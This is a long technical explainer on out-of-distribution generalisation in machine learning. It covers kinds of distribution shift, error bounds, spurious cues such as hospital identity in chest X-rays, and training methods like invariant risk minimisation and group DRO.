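# Out-of-distribution generalisation and relational reasoning in machine learning

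## What does it mean for a model to generalise beyond its training data?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on cases drawn from a different distribution than its training examples. A distribution describes how probable each kind of input and answer is. It changes when a second hospital installs a medical classifier, or when users start asking a language model about a law passed last week. Relational reasoning is the ability to draw conclusions from how things relate to one another, rather than from the features of each one alone. The two topics are connected because a few relations can link people, objects or numbers in far more arrangements than any training set contains.

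### Training and testing under one distribution

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, takes a film and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained such classifiers on films from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested them on films from both systems and from a third in Indiana.

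Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called a loss. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model's risk is its average loss over the whole distribution, so with this loss the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, since that would require every film the hospital could ever produce. Ordinary training instead searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss on n films with known diagnoses. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

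Low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Developers therefore hold some cases back and measure the error on those. For the NIH and Mount Sinai chest films, Zech and colleagues put 70% of patients into training, 10% into tuning and 20% into the test, and kept all of each patient's films in the same group. The NIH collection had 112,120 films from only 30,805 patients, and testing a model on another film of a patient it was trained on tells us little about how it handles new cases.

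That precaution protects the independence of training and test cases, but every such test also assumes that both come from the same distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that ERM can do well when these assumptions hold and may fail severely when they do not. A random split of one hospital's films ensures that they hold, so it cannot show how the model will perform at the next hospital.

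### What can change at a new hospital

We can split a distribution over films x and diagnoses y into how common each kind of film is, P(x), and how probable pneumonia is given the film, P(y | x). We can also split it into the rate of disease, P(y), and how films from sick and healthy patients look, P(x | y). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook of deep-learning theory, classifies the common distribution shifts by which of these parts stays fixed.

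In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, so a classifier trained on chest X-rays from one and used at the other would receive a different mix of images, even if the same X-ray would warrant the same diagnosis at both.

In label shift, the rate of disease changes while sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. Here, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. If some shadow is ten times as common in films with pneumonia as in films without, then by Bayes' rule a film with that shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% chance at the NIH. A classifier that has learned the Mount Sinai rate will therefore report far too much pneumonia at the other two, even though it detects such shadows as well as before.

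Concept shift is a change in the rule P(y | x). It can come from medical differences or from differences in how the labels are produced. Curators in Indiana labelled X-rays by reading the radiologists' reports, the NIH applied hand-written rules to its reports, and Zech and colleagues labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays with a statistical text classifier they had fitted to 405 reports. The same X-ray could therefore be labelled as pneumonia under one procedure and as clear under another.

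Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups in the data. Among the Mount Sinai portable films with a recorded department, about 93% came from inpatient wards and 7% from the emergency department. If a classifier misclassified 4% of ward films and 20% of emergency films, its overall error would be about 5% with that mixture and 12% if the two groups were equally common, even though its error rate on each group stayed the same.

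These categories overlap. The Bayes calculation above shows that a new disease rate also changes P(y | x), so label shift looks like concept shift to anyone who looks only at the predictions. The textbook warns that people name a shift without checking that the part they assume is stable really is.

The drop in performance at a new site varies considerably. A common measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The classifier from Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new films from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on films from the NIH. Its AUC of 0.756 in Indiana was statistically indistinguishable from the Mount Sinai result. In *NeuroPlast*, a classifier trained on children's films from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on films from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of pneumonias but correctly identified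 only 59.4% of the normal films as normal. By contrast, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six imaging studies, includes a chest CT model whose AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 at an outside site.

Two further changes go beyond new proportions. A film may combine familiar parts in a new way, such as a pacemaker and a collapsed lung, each common in training but never seen together. Or the hospital may want something new, such as finding rib fractures, for which the classifier has no output. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested new combinations and new operations separately. They trained small language models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters: advancing each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and rotating the string by one position. On familiar two-step sequences, the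 models got every chain of steps exactly right. When they were trained on three of the four possible sequences and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. When the test included an operation absent from training, they got 0%. These models had seen only letter puzzles, so the figures don't estimate how a large commercial model would do, but they show that a model can master each operation and still fail on a new combination of them.

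### Relations and how they combine

A relation R(x, y) is a condition that an ordered pair either meets or fails. For example, Parent(Ben, Cara) holds if Ben is a parent of Cara, in which case Parent(Cara, Ben) does not. Mathematically, the relation is the set of pairs that meet the condition. Its arity is the number of places it has. Parent has arity 2, "x sits between y and z" has arity 3, and a feature such as "x is tall" has arity 1. In radiology, whether a shadow has grown since last week is a relation between two films, so a radiologist has to compare them to judge it.

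Composition chains two relations through a shared middle term, so R followed by S holds between x and z whenever there is some y with R(x, y) and S(y, z). If Ana is Ben's sister and Ben is Cara's parent, then Sister followed by Parent holds between Ana and Cara, which makes Ana Cara's aunt. The order matters, because Parent followed by Sister links a person to a sibling of their daughter, and that sibling is usually another of the person's children. The letter operations of Zhao and colleagues are a special case, since a function is a relation that pairs each x with exactly one y.

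Ten basic relations yield 10,000 different chains of length four, so a training set can include every relation and every person many times and still miss most of the chains. A model that has learned the rule for aunts can apply it to people with new names, but a model that has only stored answers about particular families cannot. Held-out questions about the same families would not distinguish the two models.

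### What a held-out test guarantees elsewhere

How far error can rise when the distribution changes depends on how much the new distribution differs from the old one. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, each covering films together with their diagnoses. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

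Let the loss ℓ lie between 0 and B. For any threshold t, "the loss exceeds t" is an event, so its probability under Q is at most TV(P, Q) higher than under P. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral of these exceedance probabilities, which gives

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = ∫₀ᴮ [Q(ℓ > t) − P(ℓ > t)] dt ≤ B · TV(P, Q).

One gap remains, between the true risk on P and the average over n held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, limits it: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk exceeds the held-out average by no more than B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n). Adding the two steps,

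test risk ≤ held-out risk + B · TV(P, Q) + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Zhao and colleagues state a version with 2B in front of the distance and with training risk in place of held-out risk. The factor of 2 only makes the bound looser. Using training risk is a real weakness, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that was fixed before the cases were examined, and training fits the model to those same cases.

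If the loss is error, then B = 1. With a held-out error of 5% on n = 10,000 cases, δ = 0.05 and a distance of 0.2, the sampling term is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 1.2%, and the bound is 5 + 20 + 1.2, or about 26%. A hundred times as many held-out cases would cut the sampling term to 0.12% but leave the 20 points from the distance unchanged. More data from the old source improves the estimate of performance on that source but doesn't reduce its distance from the new one, and any safety case built on held-out tests has the same limit. Better mathematics can't remove the 20 points either, because if the new hospital replaces a fifth of the cases, all of them ones the model got right, with cases it gets wrong, the model's error there is 25%.

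The distance is also rarely known. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that finite samples from arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate it accurately. For example, no two X-ray films are identical, so even two batches from one hospital share no image.

A lower limit on the total variation distance is easier to get, since any single event gives one. The event "this film shows pneumonia" has probability 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, so the distance between them is at least 0.33. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the film, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The distance is therefore above 0.999, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Yet the Mount Sinai classifier lost less than a tenth of a point of AUC at the NIH. Total variation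 counts every difference between the two hospitals, including marks on the film that have no bearing on the diagnosis, although networks readily learn to use such marks as cues.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that counts only the differences that a given class of models, H, could trip over. For two models in H, consider the cases on which they disagree, and compare how common those cases are in the source and in the target. The divergence d is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of models in H. For any model h in the class, on a yes-or-no task,

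target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ,

where λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the best joint predictor: the one model in H with the lowest total over the two domains.

The proof uses the best joint predictor, g. The target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½d. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of g's source and target errors.

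Estimating each term requires different data. Source error requires labelled cases from the old hospital, which the developer has. The divergence requires films from the new hospital but not their diagnoses, and one can approximate a closely related measure by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' films apart. The best joint predictor's error, λ, requires labelled cases from the new hospital, which the developer usually lacks, so people mostly assume it is small. Ben-David and colleagues give spam filtering as a case where this assumption is reasonable, since users generally agree on what spam is. When λ is large, no model in the class performs well at both hospitals, and training on source data alone cannot be expected to produce a model that works well at the new one.

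For deep networks, the improvement over total variation can disappear. A class rich enough to contain the network that identifies the hospital also contains a model that always answers "no". These two models disagree on nearly all films from one hospital and almost none from the other, so half the divergence is again close to 1. The bound helps explain what must hold for a model to generalise, but it seldom gives a number we can rely on.

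A bound on a model's error cannot by itself guarantee accuracy on kinds of cases missing from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a short argument for this. Suppose a model trained at one hospital is used at another, where a tenth of the patients are of a kind that the first hospital never saw. There could be two worlds that are identical at the first hospital but have opposite diagnoses for every one of these patients. The training data is the same in both worlds, so the model is the same, and each answer it gives on these patients is wrong in one of the two. In at least one world, it is therefore wrong on at least half of the group, which adds at least five percentage points to its overall error. Ruling out that world requires either an assumption about how the new cases resemble the old ones or labels from the new hospital.

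In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value where source and target inputs don't overlap, because it depends on the old rule's answer for inputs the old distribution never produces. They instead use optimal transport to match each source case with nearby target cases, and compare the labels within each match. The resulting bound can be estimated from labelled samples of both domains and covers regression as well as classification. It assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change between neighbouring inputs, and for a deep network that limit may be very high.

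### When nobody can state the training distribution

Everything so far assumes that someone can specify P. This is often impossible for a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data and then used for many tasks. Yu and colleagues ask what a shift means after such extensive pretraining. The test cases may have been in the pretraining data, and a fall in accuracy reflects distance from all the data the model was trained on rather than from the last dataset it was tuned on.

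A foundation model also has more than one training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage: pretraining on raw text or images, tuning on instructions with model answers, and later training on human preferences. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for pretraining but unfamiliar from instruction tuning. Failure on such a request would point to trouble following instructions rather than missing knowledge. This definition is clearer than one based on a single training distribution, but applying it requires estimating how likely an input was at each stage, and developers seldom publish the information needed to do so. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they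 disclose, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque areas.

The target distribution is also hard to pin down. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats and scoring rules, any of which can differ when the model is used. It adds that users adapt their prompts to the model's answers, so those answers influence the distribution of later prompts.

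One solution is to set up a small experiment in which the training data is fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding (2026)* does this with a model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that contain practically no typing errors. Misspelling a chosen share of the words then moves the text away from the training data by a known amount. For models already in use, outsiders depend on newly made tests. Yu and colleagues cite ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken so that no model could have trained on them, but note that later training sets may include them.

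## Why do models learn cues that fail elsewhere?

Ordinary training favours any feature that lowers the average loss on the training examples, whether or not it predicts the answer on other data. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts well in training but not reliably elsewhere. Nobody knows exactly how strong such cues are in natural data, so much of the research uses artificial data sets in which the researchers choose every probability.

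### The coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the best-known of these data sets from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits zero to four the label 0 and the digits five to nine the label 1. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a model that recognised every digit would be right 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test domain.

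ERM pools the two training domains. If they are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. Colour and shape err independently, which fixes how often each is right:

| Which cue matches the label | Training domains, pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

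Following colour instead of shape lets a model correctly classify an extra 21.25% of the training images, but it misclassifies another 11.25% that shape would have got right, so its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. Combining the two cues doesn't improve training accuracy, because colour is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. On the test images, following colour gives 10% accuracy, while following shape would still give 75%.

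The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. It must have memorised some individual images, since no rule based on colour and shape can be expected to beat 85%. A network trained on grey versions of the same images scored 73.0% at test. The only sign in the training data that colour was unreliable was that it matched the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. Pooling the domains hid this difference. Invariant risk minimisation, the remedy the paper is named after, uses it.

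### When the stable cue is perfect

Colour has an advantage in this example because the flipped labels limit how accurately shape can predict the label. Networks also fail when the stable features are almost enough to predict the label by themselves. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six image networks to tell men from women in photographs of faces, with hair colour tied to gender in the training set. The networks averaged 99.1% accuracy on new photographs with the same pairing and 28.3% when the pairing changed, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

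In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) used linear classifiers to identify two reasons models learn cues that fail elsewhere, geometric skew and statistical skew. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total is its answer. The margin is the size of the total, counted as negative if the answer is wrong.

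Geometric skew affects the classifier that training approaches in the long run. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. When a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

Suppose we want to tell cows from camels in photographs. The animal's shape is a stable feature, always positive for cows and negative for camels, but its magnitude is small in a few hard photographs. The background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Among the many photographs with the usual background, the smallest magnitude of the shape feature is 0.1. The few photographs with the unusual background happen to include no hard cases, and the smallest magnitude among them is 1.

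A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 10 to give the faint cow a margin of 1, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. Weights of 1.82 on shape and 0.82 on background also give a margin of 1, both for the faint cow on grass (0.18 + 0.82) and for the clear cow on sand (1.82 − 0.82). The overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, is then about 2 instead of 10, so training arrives at this second solution. A faint cow on sand then scores 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, and the classifier labels it a camel.

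How much the classifier relies on the background depends on r, the size of the weights needed to classify the unusual photographs by shape alone divided by the size needed to classify all the photographs that way. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on a cue with values ±1 is at least 1 − 2√r. As the correlation gets stronger, the unusual group shrinks, r falls towards 0 and the weight on the cue approaches 1. Reversing the cue then changes a margin of 1 to −1, so the photograph is misclassified. On real images, they found that the weights needed grow with the number of examples, and they suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases.

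Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the stable feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the cue equals the label with probability p. In the long run, training approaches a classifier that ignores the cue. At the start, however, every example has about the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the stable feature and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the cue, or 0.8 if p = 0.9.

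Later steps reduce the cue's share more and more slowly, because examples that the model already gets right have little effect on the weights. The cue's influence relative to the stable feature falls as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so it takes about a million steps to reach half its level at a thousand.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether neural networks rely more on a cue simply because it agrees with the label more often. They made two copies of each image, one in which the cue agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue.

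### The preference for simple features

Both skews can occur even when the stable feature is as easy to learn as the cue, and the problem is worse when the cue is easier, as it often is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that each joined a digit to a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. When they shuffled the digits between images after training, performance dropped to chance. Shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference, so the networks had learned only the digits. In their synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex features could have given 100%.

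*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task in which the stable signal is a relation. The label depends on whether two bits differ, so neither bit is informative by itself. A third bit usually agrees with the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. Once that bit gives most examples a wide margin, those examples have little further effect on the weights, and learning of the relation stalls.

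If exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the relation if the third bit were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when exceptions keep a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the relation but also retains the cue.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a model learns a spurious cue faster than the stable feature early in training. The cue's strength times its correlation with the label must exceed the stable feature's strength. A cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8, so it must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the stable feature.

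More training data can change which cue a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, made up of a rule and the corrections it needs. The rule's length is fixed, but the corrections grow with the number of examples. A cue that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47 bits of correction per example. If a perfect rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 21,000 examples. By the same reasoning, more data can also justify the extra length of a complicated cue that is itself unreliable.

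### When the training data leaves a tie

In the coloured digits, the training data favours the wrong cue, so repeated training runs should all go wrong in much the same way. In other cases, the data favours neither cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may still behave very differently after a shift.

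Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D. That rate is 0.3 per day if β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also if β = 0.4 and D = 10. The two epidemics look the same in early data, but infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first case and 40% in the second.

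The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

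Researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. On the held-out test, all matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women, and compared this with the real share of women in each job. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The held-out test therefore gave almost no information about how much a particular version relied on gender stereotypes.

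### Hospital identity in chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers that exploited a spurious cue, the hospital each film came from. Pneumonia was far more common in the films from Mount Sinai than in those from the NIH, so ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections combined. A classifier trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new films from the same hospitals. Within each hospital, where the cue couldn't help, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. On films from Indiana, which weren't in its training data, it reached 0.815.

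To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from these hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from these hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

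This is strong evidence that hospital identity inflates the held-out score, but weaker evidence that it makes a classifier worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The classifier trained on both full collections even scored higher in Indiana than either classifier trained on one, though again with wide intervals.

Removing the cue would be difficult. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but other parts of the film also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

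### Spurious cues in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are trained on far broader data than one or two hospitals can supply. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether these models still rely on such cues. In a typical case, an umbrella held in sunshine might lead a model to answer that it is raining.

The researchers began with 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a spurious cue seemed to explain. For each one, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

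On the 124 original images, all 15 models tested scored between 15% and 38%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes. The generated images with the cue give a somewhat fairer comparison, although this selection affects them too. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on these and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

Warning GPT-4o about possible spurious features raised its score on the original images from 16% to 42%. Further training on generated images raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues absent from that training, but lowered it by about 14 points on ordinary questions.

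*Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that nearly all the vision-language models it tested were vulnerable to changes in an image's context. Closed commercial models did not do significantly better than open ones, and some newer models were more susceptible than older ones. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) still describes such models as prone to spurious correlations, and notes that it is hard to find cues nobody has thought to look for with existing methods. The problem has therefore persisted despite the move to broad training data, but the scores above come from models of 2025 or earlier and are a poor guide to how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail in this way.

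### When a spurious cue is worth using

However, spurious cues often carry real information. Patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have pneumonia, so a doctor who knew nothing else would be right to take the hospital into account. Discarding such a cue lowers accuracy wherever conditions match those in training. In the coloured digits, a model that uses only shape is 10 percentage points less accurate in the training domains than one that uses colour.

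Whether to give up the extra accuracy from colour depends on how often that cue will fail. If a share q of future images comes from the reversed domain and the rest resemble the training data, following colour gives an accuracy of 85 − 75q percent, against 75% for shape. Colour is therefore better on average as long as q is below about 13%, but anyone relying on it in the reversed domain would get a wrong answer nine times in ten. The objection is also weaker when several models tie on held-out data, because choosing the one that relies on the stable cue then sacrifices little or no accuracy.

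A cue may be useless even if it holds everywhere. Zech and colleagues note that NIH chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A classifier that learned to detect the tube might do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

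## Can training make a model rely on cues that hold everywhere?

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools its data, so it doesn't account for which cues vary between domains. Several methods instead keep the domains, or groups within them, separate during training and use the differences to encourage the model to rely on stable cues. These methods can help a great deal when the developer knows which cue will fail or has domains in which it clearly varies. Otherwise, they have rarely done much better than carefully tuned ERM.

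### Why a direct cause should stay reliable

The argument for these methods is causal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* illustrates it with three quantities, where X₁ is a cause of the label Y and X₂ is an effect of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Each line describes a separate mechanism, and an intervention replaces one without changing the others. Suppose an intervention sets X₂ to a million. Y still equals X₁ on average, so a model that predicts Y from X₁ alone is as accurate as before. But with σ² = 10, the most accurate linear model on the original data puts a weight of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂, so after the intervention it would predict a value near 910,000.

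The training data can reveal this danger in advance. In a domain with σ² = 20, the best weights are 0.05 and 0.95, but when X₁ is used alone, its best weight is 1 in both domains.

This reasoning requires that the mechanism producing the label stay the same everywhere, apart from limited changes in its noise. The inputs must also contain the label's direct causes, and no unmeasured variable may influence both those causes and the label. Medical images often don't contain the label's direct causes, because pneumonia causes the shadow on the film. This is why label shift, such as a change in how common pneumonia is, changes P(y | x).

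A feature can also be stable without being a cause of the label, so restricting a model to causes can make it much less accurate. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, constructed an example with two training domains and a target domain. A classifier that used the direct causes plus one unstable feature had error rates of 1% and 4% in the training domains and 49% in the target. A classifier that used only the direct causes had an error rate of 20% in all three domains. A classifier that used only an effect of the label, produced by the same mechanism in every domain, had error rates of 3% to 5%.

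### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for stable features without requiring a causal diagram. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which acts on those features. It searches for representations for which the same classifier is best in every training domain, then selects the one with the lowest total loss. The developer must supply labelled examples and the domain of each.

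Solving that problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every domain at each step. The practical version therefore fixes w as multiplication by 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the loss in domain e. The derivative is zero when scaling all the model's outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in that domain. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

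In the coloured digits, a model that follows colour minimises its pooled loss by giving the label indicated by colour a probability of 85%. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so the model is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. If the loss is the negative log probability of the right label, the derivatives in the two domains are about +0.087 and −0.087 respectively. They cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the model unchanged, but their squares sum to 0.015.

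Shape matches the label in 75% of images in both domains, so a model that follows shape with 75% confidence has a penalty of zero. Its loss, summed over the two domains, is 0.28 higher than the colour model's. The shape model therefore has the lower total of the two once λ exceeds about 19.

The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 70.8% in the training domains and 66.9% in the reversed one, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% for ERM.

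But the penalty is a weak check because it depends on only one number per domain. If a model is overconfident on some images in a domain and underconfident on others, the errors can cancel. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that the practical version can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and can then do worse than ERM in new domains. In its coloured-digit experiments, the failure was clearest when colour was the stable cue and shape was not.

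The link between the spurious cue and the label also has to vary between the training domains. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours and changed only how often each colour appeared, from 60:40 in one domain to 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM. If the labels share no colours, colour predicts the label perfectly in both domains, so IRM's penalty does not discourage the model from using it.

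Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across training domains carries over to new domains, but their proof covers only linear models and requires many training domains. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs), the number required is roughly d − r + d/r. For 100 inputs and a rank of 10, that is 100 domains. Two domains were enough for the coloured digits, but no comparable theorem covers deep networks.

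### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently fares worst:

minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

In practice, training keeps raising the weight of groups with high loss. This protects against any new mixture of the same groups, since the error on a mixture can't exceed the error on its worst group. The developer has to label the group of every training example, but the finished model doesn't need group labels.

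The choice of groups determines which cue the model learns. If the groups are the two training domains of the coloured digits, a model that follows colour has a worst-group error of 20%, against 25% for one that follows shape, so group DRO still favours colour. If each combination of label and colour is a group instead, the model that follows colour gets every image wrong in two of the four groups, while the one that follows shape still has an error of 25% in all of them.

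In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to predict whether hair is blond or dark. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training images.

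ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Switching to group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, did not change worst-group accuracy on CelebA. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so every group's training loss falls almost to zero and group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

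Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. When they ended training early, accuracy on the worst group in CelebA reached 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ERM, also stopped early. Average accuracy was 91.8%, about three points below ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0%. Strongly penalising the size of the weights had a similar effect on both image datasets but didn't help on a language task.

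### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO retrains the whole network, which may be unnecessary because a network that relies on a spurious cue has often learned the stable feature as well. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used ERM to train a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. On ordinary test images, the network scored 38.4% on the worst group. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, it scored 94%, almost as high as the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

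Their remedy freezes everything except the final layer, which weighs the features and produces the answer. It then fits a new final layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Background no longer predicts the label in that set, so relying on it would not improve the new layer's predictions. This takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large networks trained on ImageNet. Reusing the original training images works less well than using held-out ones.

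The method can't recover a feature that the network hasn't kept. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case with images that paired a digit with a vehicle. When the digit was a perfect cue, they couldn't recover the vehicle well from the final features, because it was so much harder to learn than the digit. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They selected features from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

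### Matching representations across domains

Other methods are designed to give the features the same distribution in every domain. In adversarial training, a second network learns to identify the domain from the features, while the main network learns to predict the label and make the domain hard to identify. CORAL is a simpler method that penalises differences between domains in the features' means and covariances. Both methods can use unlabelled examples from the target domain.

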